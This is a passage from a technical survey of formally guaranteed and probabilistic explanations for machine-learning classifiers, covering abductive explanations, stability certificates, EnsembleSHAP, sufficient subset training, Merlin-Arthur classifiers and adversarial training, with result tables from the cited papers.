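| Leaves | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The comparison favours group explanations, because the members' rankings also come from abductive explanations. The first column, where δ is 0, is more informative. There the method explains the average member at its exact values, and on three of the five datasets this did as well as any wider range, to two decimal places. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing a typical input to explain. Explaining the average took about a tenth of the time needed to explain every member, and did not take longer for larger groups.

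### Looking for the widest explanation

People usually receive only one explanation of a decision. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* that it should be the one that applies most broadly, because that one is most likely to seem sensible. For the neuron, it is easy to calculate the share of all possible inputs that an explanation covers. The lower limits in the table are approximate because some of the exact values would give a score of 0.

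| Explanation | a | b | c | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary {a, b} | 0.9 | 0.8 | any | 0% |
| Widened, a first | 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | any | 8.0% |
| Widened, b first | 0.9 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 | any | 8.0% |
| Twostep, half the room | 0.675 to 1 | 0.65 to 1 | any | 11.4% |
| δ-robust, δ just below 0.2 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | any | 12.0% |
| Widest with a and b | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | any | 12.5% |
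| Widest with all three | 0.675 to 1 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 | 14.8% |

In this example, the δ-robust explanation covers more inputs than either of the greedily widened ones, although its ranges were not individually widened to their limits. The explanation with the most coverage includes c, even though a and b are enough to imply the prediction. Excluding low values of c allows ranges for a and b that are wide enough to increase coverage overall. A method that starts with the abductive explanation {a, b} and only widens its ranges cannot find this explanation, so using few features and covering many inputs are separate goals.

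Finding the widest explanation takes much more computation than finding any inflated one, according to *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*. Volume may also be the wrong thing to maximise, because it gives impossible inputs the same weight as common ones. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* (2024) instead has the user supply reference cases and requires the explanation to cover enough of them. The paper proves that this requirement moves the problem into a harder complexity class.

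### Regions that relate features to each other

A separate range for each feature always produces a box, but a classifier's decision often depends on a combination of features. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, illustrate the difference with a small network that has three features, each between 0 and 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), they give three explanations of the same prediction:

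- x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3, an ordinary abductive explanation that covers a line with no volume;
- x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₃ between 3 and 4, which covers 19% of all inputs;
- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4, which covers half of them.

The condition on the sum is the shortest and most general, because it allows a low value of one feature if the other is high.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, to find such conditions. The statement that the input is x contradicts the statement that the network assigns the input to a different class from the one it predicts for x. A solver can construct a third statement, the interpolant, from a proof of this contradiction. The interpolant follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and uses only features that appear in both. Every input that satisfies it must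 therefore get the same class as x.

They compared this with other explanations of a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. The network has one hidden layer of 50 neurons.

| Explanation | Features no longer fixed at one value | Conditions | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Separate ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
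| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

About a fifth of the features stayed at their exact values even after widening, although Labbaf and colleagues had limited the number of attempts to widen each range. Interpolation freed every feature from its exact value with a single call. In most comparisons, however, the interpolation region and the box each covered some inputs that the other did not.

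The drawback is that these explanations can be hard to read. An explanation with 51 inequalities, each of which may combine several features, is of little use to a doctor. Removing all the unnecessary inequalities left about six on average, but increased the computation time from 0.04 to 8 seconds. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, interpolation produced 209 inequalities per image, and the simplification did not finish within the two-hour limit for 50 images.

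Plots can help readers understand these explanations, but they are easy to misread. Labbaf and colleagues plot regions for pairs of features, such as age and cholesterol. These regions are projections, so they include a pair of values if the explanation covers it with at least one combination of values for the other 11 features. With one variant of the method, the projection filled the entire plot even though the explanation did not cover all inputs. Labbaf and colleagues can also interpolate over two features and keep the rest fixed. This shows exactly how the two features trade off, but only for patients who have those fixed values for all the other features.

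### Rules for many predictions

In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) combine the explanations of many predictions into rules for the whole model. They study networks that sort scientific papers by topic, using the words in each paper and in papers up to two citations away. The network's score is a weighted sum, so the worst case can be computed by addition, as for the neuron, and deletion takes polynomial time.

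The explanation for a single paper's predicted class can still be very long, with an average of 629 word occurrences and a maximum of 45,288 on the PubMed citation network. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore record only which words appear in an explanation and how many citations away they are. They train a decision tree to predict the neural network's output from these records, and read one rule from each path through the tree. The table compares the result with LogicXGNN, an earlier method for extracting rules. Agreement is the share of test papers for which the rules give the same class as the neural network.

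| Citation network | Rules | Agreement | LogicXGNN: rules | LogicXGNN: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77 | 90.7% | 318 | 78.6% |
| Citeseer | 72 | 83.5% | 445 | 76.6% |
| PubMed | 31 | 99.9% | 153 | 69.7% |

The ten most common of these rules cover 80% of the papers in Cora and 99% of those in PubMed. But the guarantee for the explanations does not extend to the rules, as Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge. On Citeseer, the rules give the wrong class for about one paper in six. Even for a single paper, the guarantee covers removing words that are present but not adding new ones.

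The high agreement may also be partly circular. A rule tests whether a word appears in a paper's explanation, and computing that explanation requires the network's prediction for the paper. The decision tree therefore receives inputs that already depend on the class it has to predict, and nobody can apply the rules to a new paper without running the network first.

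## Guarantees that hold with high probability

Deletion keeps a feature if the solver finds even one counterexample, however odd, so a few exceptions can make an explanation longer. For example, the neuron's explanation {a} has a precision of 98% when b and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Adding b or c is needed only because of the other 2% of cases.

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that one feature can be enough for 99% precision when certainty requires every feature. Suppose a classifier has 11 yes-or-no features and outputs the value of the first, except that it outputs 0 for the ten inputs that differ from (1, 1, …, 1) only in one of the other ten features. For the input with eleven 1s, fixing the first feature leaves 1,024 matching inputs, and 1,014 of them (99%) get class 1. But changing any single feature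 of this input gives class 0, so the only abductive explanation is the whole input, even though most people who wanted to understand the classifier would rather be told about the first feature.

### Probabilistic sufficient sets

To allow exceptions, choose a distribution D over the inputs and a threshold τ. A set S is then sufficient for the prediction f(x) if

> P(f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S) ≥ τ, where z is drawn from D.

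The left-hand side is the precision of S. If the domain is finite and every input in it has some probability, setting τ to 1 gives ordinary sufficiency. For the neuron with uniform, independent features, {b} has a precision of 65% and the empty set 50%. The minimal sets therefore depend on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold τ | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | the empty set |
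| Above 50%, up to 65% | {a} and {b} |
| Above 65%, up to 98% | {a} |
| Above 98% | {a, b} and {a, c} |

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a decision tree with three features and 32 possible inputs. For one input, the values of the first and third features together guarantee the class. Sixteen inputs share its value for the third feature, and 15 of them (93.75%) get the same class, so at a threshold of 93% the explanation shrinks from two features to one. This precision is exact, unlike Anchor's estimates, because the inputs that follow each path in a decision tree are easy to count.

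### Why another feature can lower the precision

As with the neuron's c, holding another feature can lower the precision, because it may mainly exclude inputs that get the same prediction. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, show this with a tree that has three yes-or-no features. It outputs 0 when exactly two of them are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the precision is:

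| Features held at 1 | Matching inputs | Inputs in class 1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Any two | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Any one | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| None | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |

At a threshold of 62.5%, the deletion procedure starts with all three features and keeps them all, because removing any one of them lowers the precision to 50%. It returns the whole input, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

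The set that deletion returns meets the threshold but may contain features that are not needed. Izza and colleagues call such a set locally minimal, and report that in their experiments it was usually minimal in the full sense too. For decision trees, finding a locally minimal set takes polynomial time. Deletion can also start from an abductive explanation instead of the whole input. The result then contains only features from that explanation, so a user can see which ones were dropped and how much precision was lost.

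Guaranteeing a truly minimal set is NP-hard even for decision trees, but Arenas and colleagues identify exceptions. One is a monotone tree, in which changing a 0 to a 1 never turns a positive prediction negative. For a positive prediction, holding a feature at 1 then never lowers the precision, and holding one at 0 never raises it. Deletion can therefore drop all the features with value 0 and test the rest one at a time. This shortcut does not work for the neuron, which is also monotone, because its features can take values between 0 and 1. Another exception is a tree in which every branch shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. For other trees, Arenas and colleagues translate the problem into a formula for SAT solvers, which could handle practical cases.

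### An algorithm that works for most inputs

Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a smallest probabilistic explanation is computationally hard. Blanc and colleagues avoid this difficulty by relaxing two requirements. Their algorithm has to succeed only for most inputs, and its explanations have to be short compared with the model's average rather than with the shortest explanation for the given input.

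The algorithm needs only the model's predictions. It starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that, once fixed, makes the prediction most resistant to random changes in the others. These choices follow one path through a decision tree that closely approximates the model. The full tree may be too large to build, but the path has only as many steps as the explanation has features. The algorithm then samples inputs that share the chosen features' values to estimate the precision, and returns nothing if the precision seems too low.

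The size of the explanation is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the average size of a smallest fully sufficient set. Here ε is the allowed share of exceptions and δ is the share of inputs for which the algorithm may fail. The bound does not depend on how many features the model has. Anchor has no such bound, and Blanc and colleagues note that its search can return nearly all the features of a model whose smallest explanations contain only two features on average.

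A single tree also prevents an input from matching two different explanations, as can happen with anchors, because every input follows exactly one path. The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes yes-or-no features and uniformly random inputs. An algorithm that succeeds on 99% of random bit strings could fail on every real loan application, since real applications may be a tiny fraction of all possible strings.

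### Hard stability: showing more of the image

For images, LIME and SHAP score each patch, and users often see only the highest-scoring ones. One can test such an explanation by blanking out the other patches and checking whether the classifier still predicts the same class. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show that even when an explanation passes this test, revealing more of the image can change the prediction. A network recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the patches that SHAP scored highest, but predicted an axolotl when one more patch was visible.

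An explanation is hard-stable with radius r if showing any r or fewer additional features never changes the predicted class. If this holds for every number of additional features, the explanation is a sufficient set for the domain where each feature outside it is either blank or has its original value. With n features and k of them shown, there are 2^(n−k) such inputs, too many to check one by one.

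Xue and colleagues therefore replace the classifier with a smoothed version, which works in three steps:

1. Make copies of the input, keeping each feature with probability λ and setting it to zero otherwise.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Average the class probabilities.

Suppose the explanation now gains one patch. In copies where the random masking blanks that patch anyway, nothing changes. The patch survives in only a share λ of the copies, so the average probability of any class changes by at most λ. After r additions, the leading class can have lost at most rλ and its closest rival can have gained at most rλ. The guaranteed radius is therefore

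> r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities when only the explanation is visible. If λ is 1/8 and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, r is 2.8, so the class is safe against any two additional patches.

If each feature were masked independently, an exact average would need 2^n masked copies of an input with n features. Xue and colleagues instead make the maskings depend on each other. Each feature has a fixed position on a circle, and a random rotation decides which features fall inside the arc that is kept. With 64 possible rotations, 64 runs of the classifier give the exact average, so the guarantee is proven rather than estimated.

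In practice, however, the guarantee covers only small changes. The difference p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed 1, so the radius is never more than 1/(2λ). In the experiments, each ImageNet photograph had 64 patches. Even with λ at 1/8, which blanks seven eighths of the visible patches on average, the guarantee covers at most four additional patches, or 6% of the image. On 250 test images, searches for additions that would change the class often failed, even with additions covering up to half the image. A failed search does not prove that no such addition exists, but Xue and colleagues take these failures as a sign that their bound is quite conservative.

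Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because the classifier receives less of each input. The loss was largest for ResNet50, an older type of image network, and smaller for an image transformer and a text transformer. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that uses the original network would have to replace it for the guarantee to cover its predictions.

### Soft stability: estimating the share of safe additions

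*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* drops the requirement that every addition be safe. Its measure, soft stability, is the share of all additions of up to r features that leave the class unchanged. To estimate this share, the method picks N additions at random, runs the classifier on each, and counts how often the class stays the same. The estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if

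> N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both at 0.1, this gives 150 runs, whatever the size of the network or image. The method works on the original classifier, without smoothing.

If the class never changes in the sample, fewer runs are enough to show that at most a share ε of additions would change it. The bound is then N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

| ε | δ | Runs to estimate any share | Runs if the class never changes |
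|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 150 | 22 |
| 1% | 5% | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1,844,440 | 2,995 |

The second bound is weaker than hard stability, although the paper describes it as certifying hard stability. In the experiments, each image had 196 patches and the explanation showed 49, which leaves 10,879 ways to add up to two patches. If 150 random additions all keep the class, we can be 90% confident that no more than about 1.5% of all additions would change it, which could still be 165 additions. For a radius this small, running the network on all 10,879 would show whether any addition changes the class, without smoothing. A radius of three would take more than half a million runs.

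The share is also harder to interpret at large radii. Every addition is equally likely to be sampled, and there are far more ways to add 74 of the 147 hidden patches than to add five, so at a radius of 100, nearly all sampled additions contain between 60 and 90 patches. An explanation that often fails when a few patches are added could still get a high score. The paper mentions a more cautious alternative, which measures the share separately for each number of added features and reports the lowest.

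The experiments covered 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 short texts from Twitter. For images, LIME and SHAP had the highest soft stability, followed by two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than randomly chosen patches. For text, the methods were harder to tell apart. The sampled guarantees remained informative at radii where the smoothing-based ones no longer applied, although for text a heavily smoothed model could give comparable guarantees at small radii. This comparison favours sampling, because it is easier to show that a share of additions is safe than to show that every addition is.

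Mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or more, often increased soft stability with little loss of accuracy, especially for transformers. The paper also proves that smoothing improves a lower bound on soft stability: it multiplies the gap between the bound and 100% by λ. This does not prove that soft stability itself increases for every explanation.

### Detecting the words an attacker changed

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, give a different guarantee, which concerns an attacker who changes a few words to make a classifier err while keeping the explanation largely unchanged. The altered words get low scores, so anyone who checks the explanation overlooks them.

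The method works for random-subspace ensembles, which run a base model on many random subsets of the words and take a majority vote. Developers use these ensembles to defend against altered inputs. A word's score is the share of votes for the predicted class among the subsets that contain the word, divided by the total number of words. The scores add up to the overall share of votes for that class. The ensemble has already collected the votes, so computing the scores takes almost no extra time.

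An attacker can change only the votes of subsets that contain an altered word. To make the wrong class win, the attacker needs many such subsets to vote for it, which tends to raise the scores of the altered words. From this, Wang and Jia derive a lower bound on how many altered words are among the e highest-scoring words when an attacker changes at most T words and the prediction changes. They computed the bound from 10,000 subsets per text, at 99% confidence. The guaranteed share of altered words detected was larger when the explanation listed more words and smaller when the attacker could change more.

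Wang and Jia also tested actual attacks on film reviews, in which hidden trigger words caused a wrong prediction. The five highest-scoring words included 89% of the triggers on average, against 49% for Shapley values. Part of this advantage may arise because they computed the Shapley values for the base model rather than the ensemble, which would have taken too long.

The certificate does not cover the attack that Ghorbani and colleagues studied, which changes the explanation but not the prediction. It also does not show that the highest-scoring words imply the prediction.

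### Adding features is not the same as changing the input

Hard and soft stability only cover changes that restore masked features to their original values. An explanation can therefore be perfectly stable in this sense and still fail after a tiny change to the input.

For the neuron, if blank features are set to 0, the explanation {a, c} for (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) gives the input (0.9, 0, 0.3), which is in class 1 with a score of 0.1. Adding b raises the score to 0.9, so the explanation is hard-stable at every radius. Lowering a to 0.84 does not change the neuron's prediction with all three features present, but it lowers the score with b blank to −0.02. Then a and c no longer guarantee the prediction, even when b can only be blank or have its original value.

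A stable explanation can also give a different class from the full input. The empty explanation for the same input gives (0, 0, 0), which is in class 0. Adding a, b or c alone does not change the class, so the empty explanation is hard-stable with radius 1, although the neuron predicts class 1 for the full input. Xue and colleagues therefore also report whether the visible part gets the same class as the whole input. Soft stability does not include this check, so a high value means little without it.

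| Guarantee | What may change | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic sufficiency | features outside the explanation, at random | the class, with a stated probability |
| Hard stability | up to r blank features get their original values back | the class given to the visible part, every time |
| Soft stability | the same, at random | the share of additions that keep this class |
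| EnsembleSHAP | up to T features, chosen by an attacker | some changed features rank highly if the class changes |

### How much a high probability is worth

Precision depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the model. If b and c are each still uniform but always equal, fixing a preserves the neuron's prediction only when b is above 0.1. The precision of {a} then falls from 98% to 90%, so {a} no longer meets a 95% threshold.

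One reply is to take the distribution from a real dataset, which Bassan and colleagues note can include complex dependencies between features that an assumption of independence rules out. But the definition counts only the inputs that agree exactly with x on the named features. If no one else in the data has an applicant's exact income, an explanation that names only income has a precision of 100%, based on that one applicant. Using income bands instead of exact values reduces this problem, but someone has to choose the bands.

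Proofs also depend on a choice of domain, but choosing too large a domain only makes the explanation longer, because a set that is sufficient over a large domain is also sufficient over every part of it. A precision measured over a large population, however, may be far higher than the precision within a smaller group of that population.

Sampling can also produce inputs that never occur. If b and c are always equal, sampling them independently almost always gives an impossible pair. Blanking out patches causes a similar problem, because a network trained on complete photographs may react to the blank areas themselves. Xue and colleagues therefore train their networks further on partly blanked images, and Wang and Jia do the same with masked text. This makes such inputs familiar to the model but also changes the model being explained. Measuring soft stability requires no retraining, but according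 to the paper, the result depends on how features are hidden.

The most serious objection is that the exceptions may be the cases that matter. Suppose 95% of applicants have values of b and c spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the other 5% belong to a group in which both lie between 0 and 0.2. For applicants with a at 0.9, the explanation {a} has an overall precision of 95.6% and passes a 95% threshold. But it is wrong half the time within the small group, which accounts for more than half of all the exceptions. An attacker makes this worse by searching for exceptions instead of meeting them at random. The soft-stability paper concedes that, for this reason, its guarantees may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

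Supporters of probabilistic explanations can answer that the threshold is adjustable and that a known error rate is better than an unknown one. Izza and colleagues reject model-agnostic methods for high-risk uses, but accept exceptions when they can count them exactly. Raising the threshold gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one exception. It protects groups better, especially if someone measures the precision for each group separately. In the example, ten random applicants from the small group would include at least one exception 99.9% of the time, but someone has to know which group to test.

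## Training networks for sufficient or stable explanations

An explanation method applied to a trained network cannot change how the network behaves. If a prediction depends on hundreds of pixels, no correct method can find ten that imply it. Some developers instead train a network to report a small sufficient set of input features with each prediction, and others train it so that its explanations change less when the input changes slightly.

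### Sufficient subset training

Bassan and colleagues introduced sufficient subset training in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, the paper that also contains the hardness proofs for smallest sufficient sets. Their networks have two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One is the usual prediction. The other gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the explanation S consists of the features whose number reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. Each training step runs the network twice:

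1. The network receives the input x and returns a class and a set S.
2. The training program keeps the features in S, replaces all the others, and runs the network on the result.

Training then minimises the sum

> prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss.

The prediction loss is high when the first pass gives the wrong class, and the faithfulness loss is high when the second pass gives a different class from the first. The size loss adds up the numbers in the second output. Without it, the network could select every feature, which is always a sufficient explanation. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tuned ξ, which controls the trade-off between faithfulness and shorter explanations.

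The replacement values can be constant, random or adversarial, to match the fixed-baseline, probabilistic and distance-restricted versions of sufficiency. For adversarial values, an attack perturbs the features outside S in ten small steps to try to change the predicted class, while keeping every pixel within 0.12 of its original value.

The table shows results for three image datasets, for film reviews (IMDB) and for pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (SNLI). Faithfulness is the share of test inputs that keep their predicted class after the replacement. The last column compares the network's accuracy with that of an ordinary network.

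| Data | Replacement | Features in explanation | Faithfulness | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | attack within 0.12 | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | attack within 0.12 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | attack within 0.12 | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
| MNIST | random values | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| MNIST | black pixels | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| IMDB | random words | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |
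| IMDB | mask symbol | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| SNLI | random words | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 |
| SNLI | mask symbol | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 |

The clearest advantage is speed. The network produces its explanation in about a millisecond or less, while Anchor, SIS and a gradient-based search took two to four and a half minutes for an ImageNet photograph. The results on explanation quality were more mixed. On SNLI, Anchor and SIS were faithful less than half the time. On ImageNet, Anchor was faithful more often than the trained network (88.94% against 80.88%), but its explanations included about 20% of the pixels. Bassan and colleagues applied the older methods to networks trained only to classify, so these comparisons also involve different networks.

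*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) applies self-explaining networks in a commercial setting and requires only that a sufficient set preserve the predicted class with high probability.

### Faithfulness tests are not proofs

A faithfulness of 99.28% means that the attack found no counterexample for 99.28% of the digits. A stronger attack or a verifier might find more counterexamples, and results on ordinary digit networks give some reason to expect this. Bassan and colleagues found that 98.08% of SIS explanations on such networks survived the attack, although they fixed only about 18 of the 784 pixels. Wu and colleagues used a verifier on another ordinary digit network, at less than half the distance, and their explanations of correct predictions averaged 177 pixels. Their network was much smaller and their explanations were not the smallest possible,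 so the two results may be compatible. But the gap is large enough that the trained explanations need checking with a verifier before anyone treats them as sufficient.

The results also depend heavily on the type of replacement. Bassan and colleagues trained networks with one type and tested them with another:

| Data | Replacement in training | Replacement in test | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
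| MNIST | attack within 0.12 | black pixels | 11.82% |
| MNIST | random values | black pixels | 8.16% |
| MNIST | black pixels | attack within 0.12 | 98.91% |
| SNLI | mask symbol | random words | 44.81% |
| SNLI | random words | mask symbol | 93.12% |
| IMDB | mask symbol | random words | 75.7% |
| IMDB | random words | mask symbol | 77.7% |

An accuracy of 11.82% is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The roughly 11 pixels that such a network selects are therefore not enough to recognise the digit when the rest of the image is black. They pass the original test because it changes each of the other pixels by at most 0.12, leaving the rest of the image largely intact.

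On CIFAR-10, explanations became larger and less faithful when the attack could change pixels more. When it could change each pixel by 0.05, explanations contained 0.91% of the pixels and were 95.09% faithful. At 0.5, they contained 31.99% and were 68.05% faithful, and accuracy was 14 points below that of an ordinary network. When pixels were replaced with random values from the full range, explanations contained half the pixels and were only 15.95% faithful. So the method has not yet produced short explanations of photographs that hold for arbitrary values of the other pixels.

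### How a selection can reveal the class

Training one network to select features and another to classify from them creates a different problem. The selector sees the whole input, so its choice of features can carry information that the features themselves do not. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, illustrate this with photographs of boats and islands, in which sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. If the selector always shows sea for boats and sky for islands, the classifier can learn this code and classify every picture correctly. But "sea" would be a useless explanation for "boat", since pictures of islands contain sea too.

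*Hide&Seek* (2026) describes the problem more generally. If the symbol that replaces a hidden feature never occurs as an ordinary value, the classifier can tell from the masked input exactly which features the selector chose. The selector could then omit a feature whenever its value falls in a certain range, and the classifier could infer the range from the omission. The feature would influence the prediction without appearing in the explanation.

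Sufficient subset training may also have this problem, at least when it replaces features with black pixels or a mask symbol. The faithfulness loss only penalises changes in the predicted class, so it would be just as low if the network recognised the class from which features are visible rather than from their values.

Wäldchen and colleagues address the problem with three programs, named after characters in a protocol from complexity theory:

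- Merlin selects features that should lead to the correct class.
- Morgana selects features that should lead to a wrong class.
- Arthur receives one of these selections, without knowing whose it is, and either names a class or answers "don't know".

If Arthur learned to classify sky as "island", Morgana could cause an error by selecting the sky in a picture of a boat. Training therefore pushes Arthur to output "don't know" when it receives only sky, so Merlin has to select something that distinguishes the classes, such as the boat.

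Wäldchen and colleagues show the effect on census data. They trained Arthur to accept only men, allowed Merlin to select a single feature, and penalised Merlin for selecting sex. When Morgana did not influence training, Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature revealed the person's sex. When Morgana was included, Merlin selected sex itself despite the penalty. When they increased the penalty, Merlin stopped selecting sex and Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, which ended the discrimination.

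The experiment left out marital status and family relationship, which are closely correlated with sex. When these are available, Merlin can use them to convey a person's sex. Wäldchen and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether that counts as discrimination.

### What the Merlin-Arthur theorems guarantee

Two error rates can be measured on test data. The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's selection, and the soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana makes Arthur name a wrong one. Both refer to whichever class has the higher rate. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound the average precision of Merlin's selections, meaning the probability that another input with the same feature values belongs to the same true class:

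> precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s/B).

B measures how unequal the classes are in size, and is 1 if they are equal. The factor k depends on how well Morgana finds misleading features compared with how well Merlin finds helpful ones. It also depends on asymmetric feature correlation, which measures whether features spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs in the other.

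The paper's example of such a dataset has 14 pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures, each with a different fish, and one picture with six pieces of fruit. The second has six pictures with one piece of fruit each and one picture with all six fish. If Merlin selects a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, Arthur classifies 12 of the 14 pictures correctly and errs only on the two pictures with six objects. Yet each fish occurs once in each class, so the precision of any single fish is 50%.

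With classes of equal size and both errors at 5%, the guaranteed precision is 90% if k is 1 but only about 61% if k is 10. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm that a dataset has a low asymmetric feature correlation, and they assume that k is small. In their tests on pairs of digits, such as 2 and 4, the resulting bound never exceeded the measured precision. It was close to the measured precision when Merlin could select many pixels, but far below it when Merlin could select only a few.

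Another theorem in the paper does not involve k. If Merlin's selections allow some Arthur to succeed on all but a share ε of inputs, even against a perfect Morgana, then Merlin's features completely determine the class within some part of the dataset that contains at least 1 − ε of it. In the example with fish and fruit, this part is the 12 pictures with a single object. A perfect Morgana would have to search every possible selection, which is feasible for a table with 14 features but not for photographs.

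Neither theorem guarantees that Merlin's selection is an abductive explanation. Arthur always gives the same answer to the same selection, but given another input that contains the same features, Merlin may select different ones, and Arthur may then name another class. The theorems limit how often inputs that share the selected features differ in their true class, but only on average over the data, so there can be exceptions for particular inputs.

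In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) apply the same approach to larger images by letting Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels. They report better results than with pixels, and less reliance on misleading shortcuts in the data. They note that neither part of k can generally be estimated from data, and that precision is hard to measure when concepts have continuous values, because the same values rarely occur twice. They therefore treat the theorem as motivation for their method and do not calculate the bound in their experiments.

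### Adversarial training and proven explanations

In adversarial training, an attack alters each training example to increase the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered version correctly. This is meant to make the network resist attacks, but it should also shorten distance-restricted explanations, because few features have to stay fixed if the network predicts the same class under most combinations of changes.

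Wu and colleagues measured this on MNIST with their verifier-based method, VeriX+, at a distance of 0.05. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained normally and one adversarially, on original digits and on digits altered by an attack.

| | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original digits | 93.76% | 92.85% |
| Accuracy on altered digits | 23.66% | 82.66% |
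| Correct originals with no adversarial example | 4% | 52.3% |
| Pixels in explanation, correct originals | 177.20 | 128.22 |
| Pixels in explanation, wrong originals | 398.85 | 311.14 |
| Pixels in explanation, correct altered digits | 466.30 | 298.57 |
| Pixels in explanation, wrong altered digits | 562.07 | 536.41 |

For correctly classified originals, explanations became 27.64% smaller on average. The full reduction was larger, because the averages leave out digits with no adversarial example, whose explanations are empty. After adversarial training, more than half of the correctly classified originals had no adversarial example, so the average covered only the digits that were hardest to protect. If empty explanations count as zero pixels, the average falls from about 170 pixels to 61, or by 64%.

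Adversarial training also helps with the other failure. It raised the share of correctly classified originals with a δ-robust explanation at δ = 0.05 from 4% to 52.3%, because such an explanation exists exactly when the network is locally robust at distance δ. Accuracy fell by less than one point for this small network.

Certified training, unlike an attack, uses proven bounds on the network's output. The training loss includes the worst output that these bounds allow, so the network learns weights that make the bounds tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval arithmetic as the core of all recent leading methods. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, notes that such methods could until recently handle only a narrow range of network designs.

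Certified training makes proofs feasible for larger networks, but it doesn't guarantee short explanations. De Palma and colleagues' largest network, CNN-7, was trained this way, and its explanations still covered more than half of each digit image.

### Adversarial training and importance maps

The evidence on methods that score pixels is more mixed. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Its concentration measure is higher when fewer pixels carry most of the importance. Its instability measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's output, so lower is better. The last two columns are for plain gradient maps.

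| Data | Training | Accuracy | Concentration | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | normal | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | adversarial, blurred | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | normal | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, blurred | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
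| ImageNette | normal | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | adversarial, blurred | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more similar before and after random noise was added, but it increased the instability measure on every dataset. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can change even when the output hardly does. The measure may also have increased because adversarial training makes the output less sensitive, which shrinks the measure's denominator. In that case, the measure can get worse while the maps become steadier.

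Blurring reduced instability, but it stayed above the level of normal training in every comparison. The same was true for integrated gradients. In a study, 65 participants rated the maps from blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. They were judging pictures, and the researchers did not prove that the highlighted pixels implied the prediction.

According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training often leads image networks to learn features that people find easier to interpret, but in other domains it can make explanations less faithful.

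### Training for low curvature

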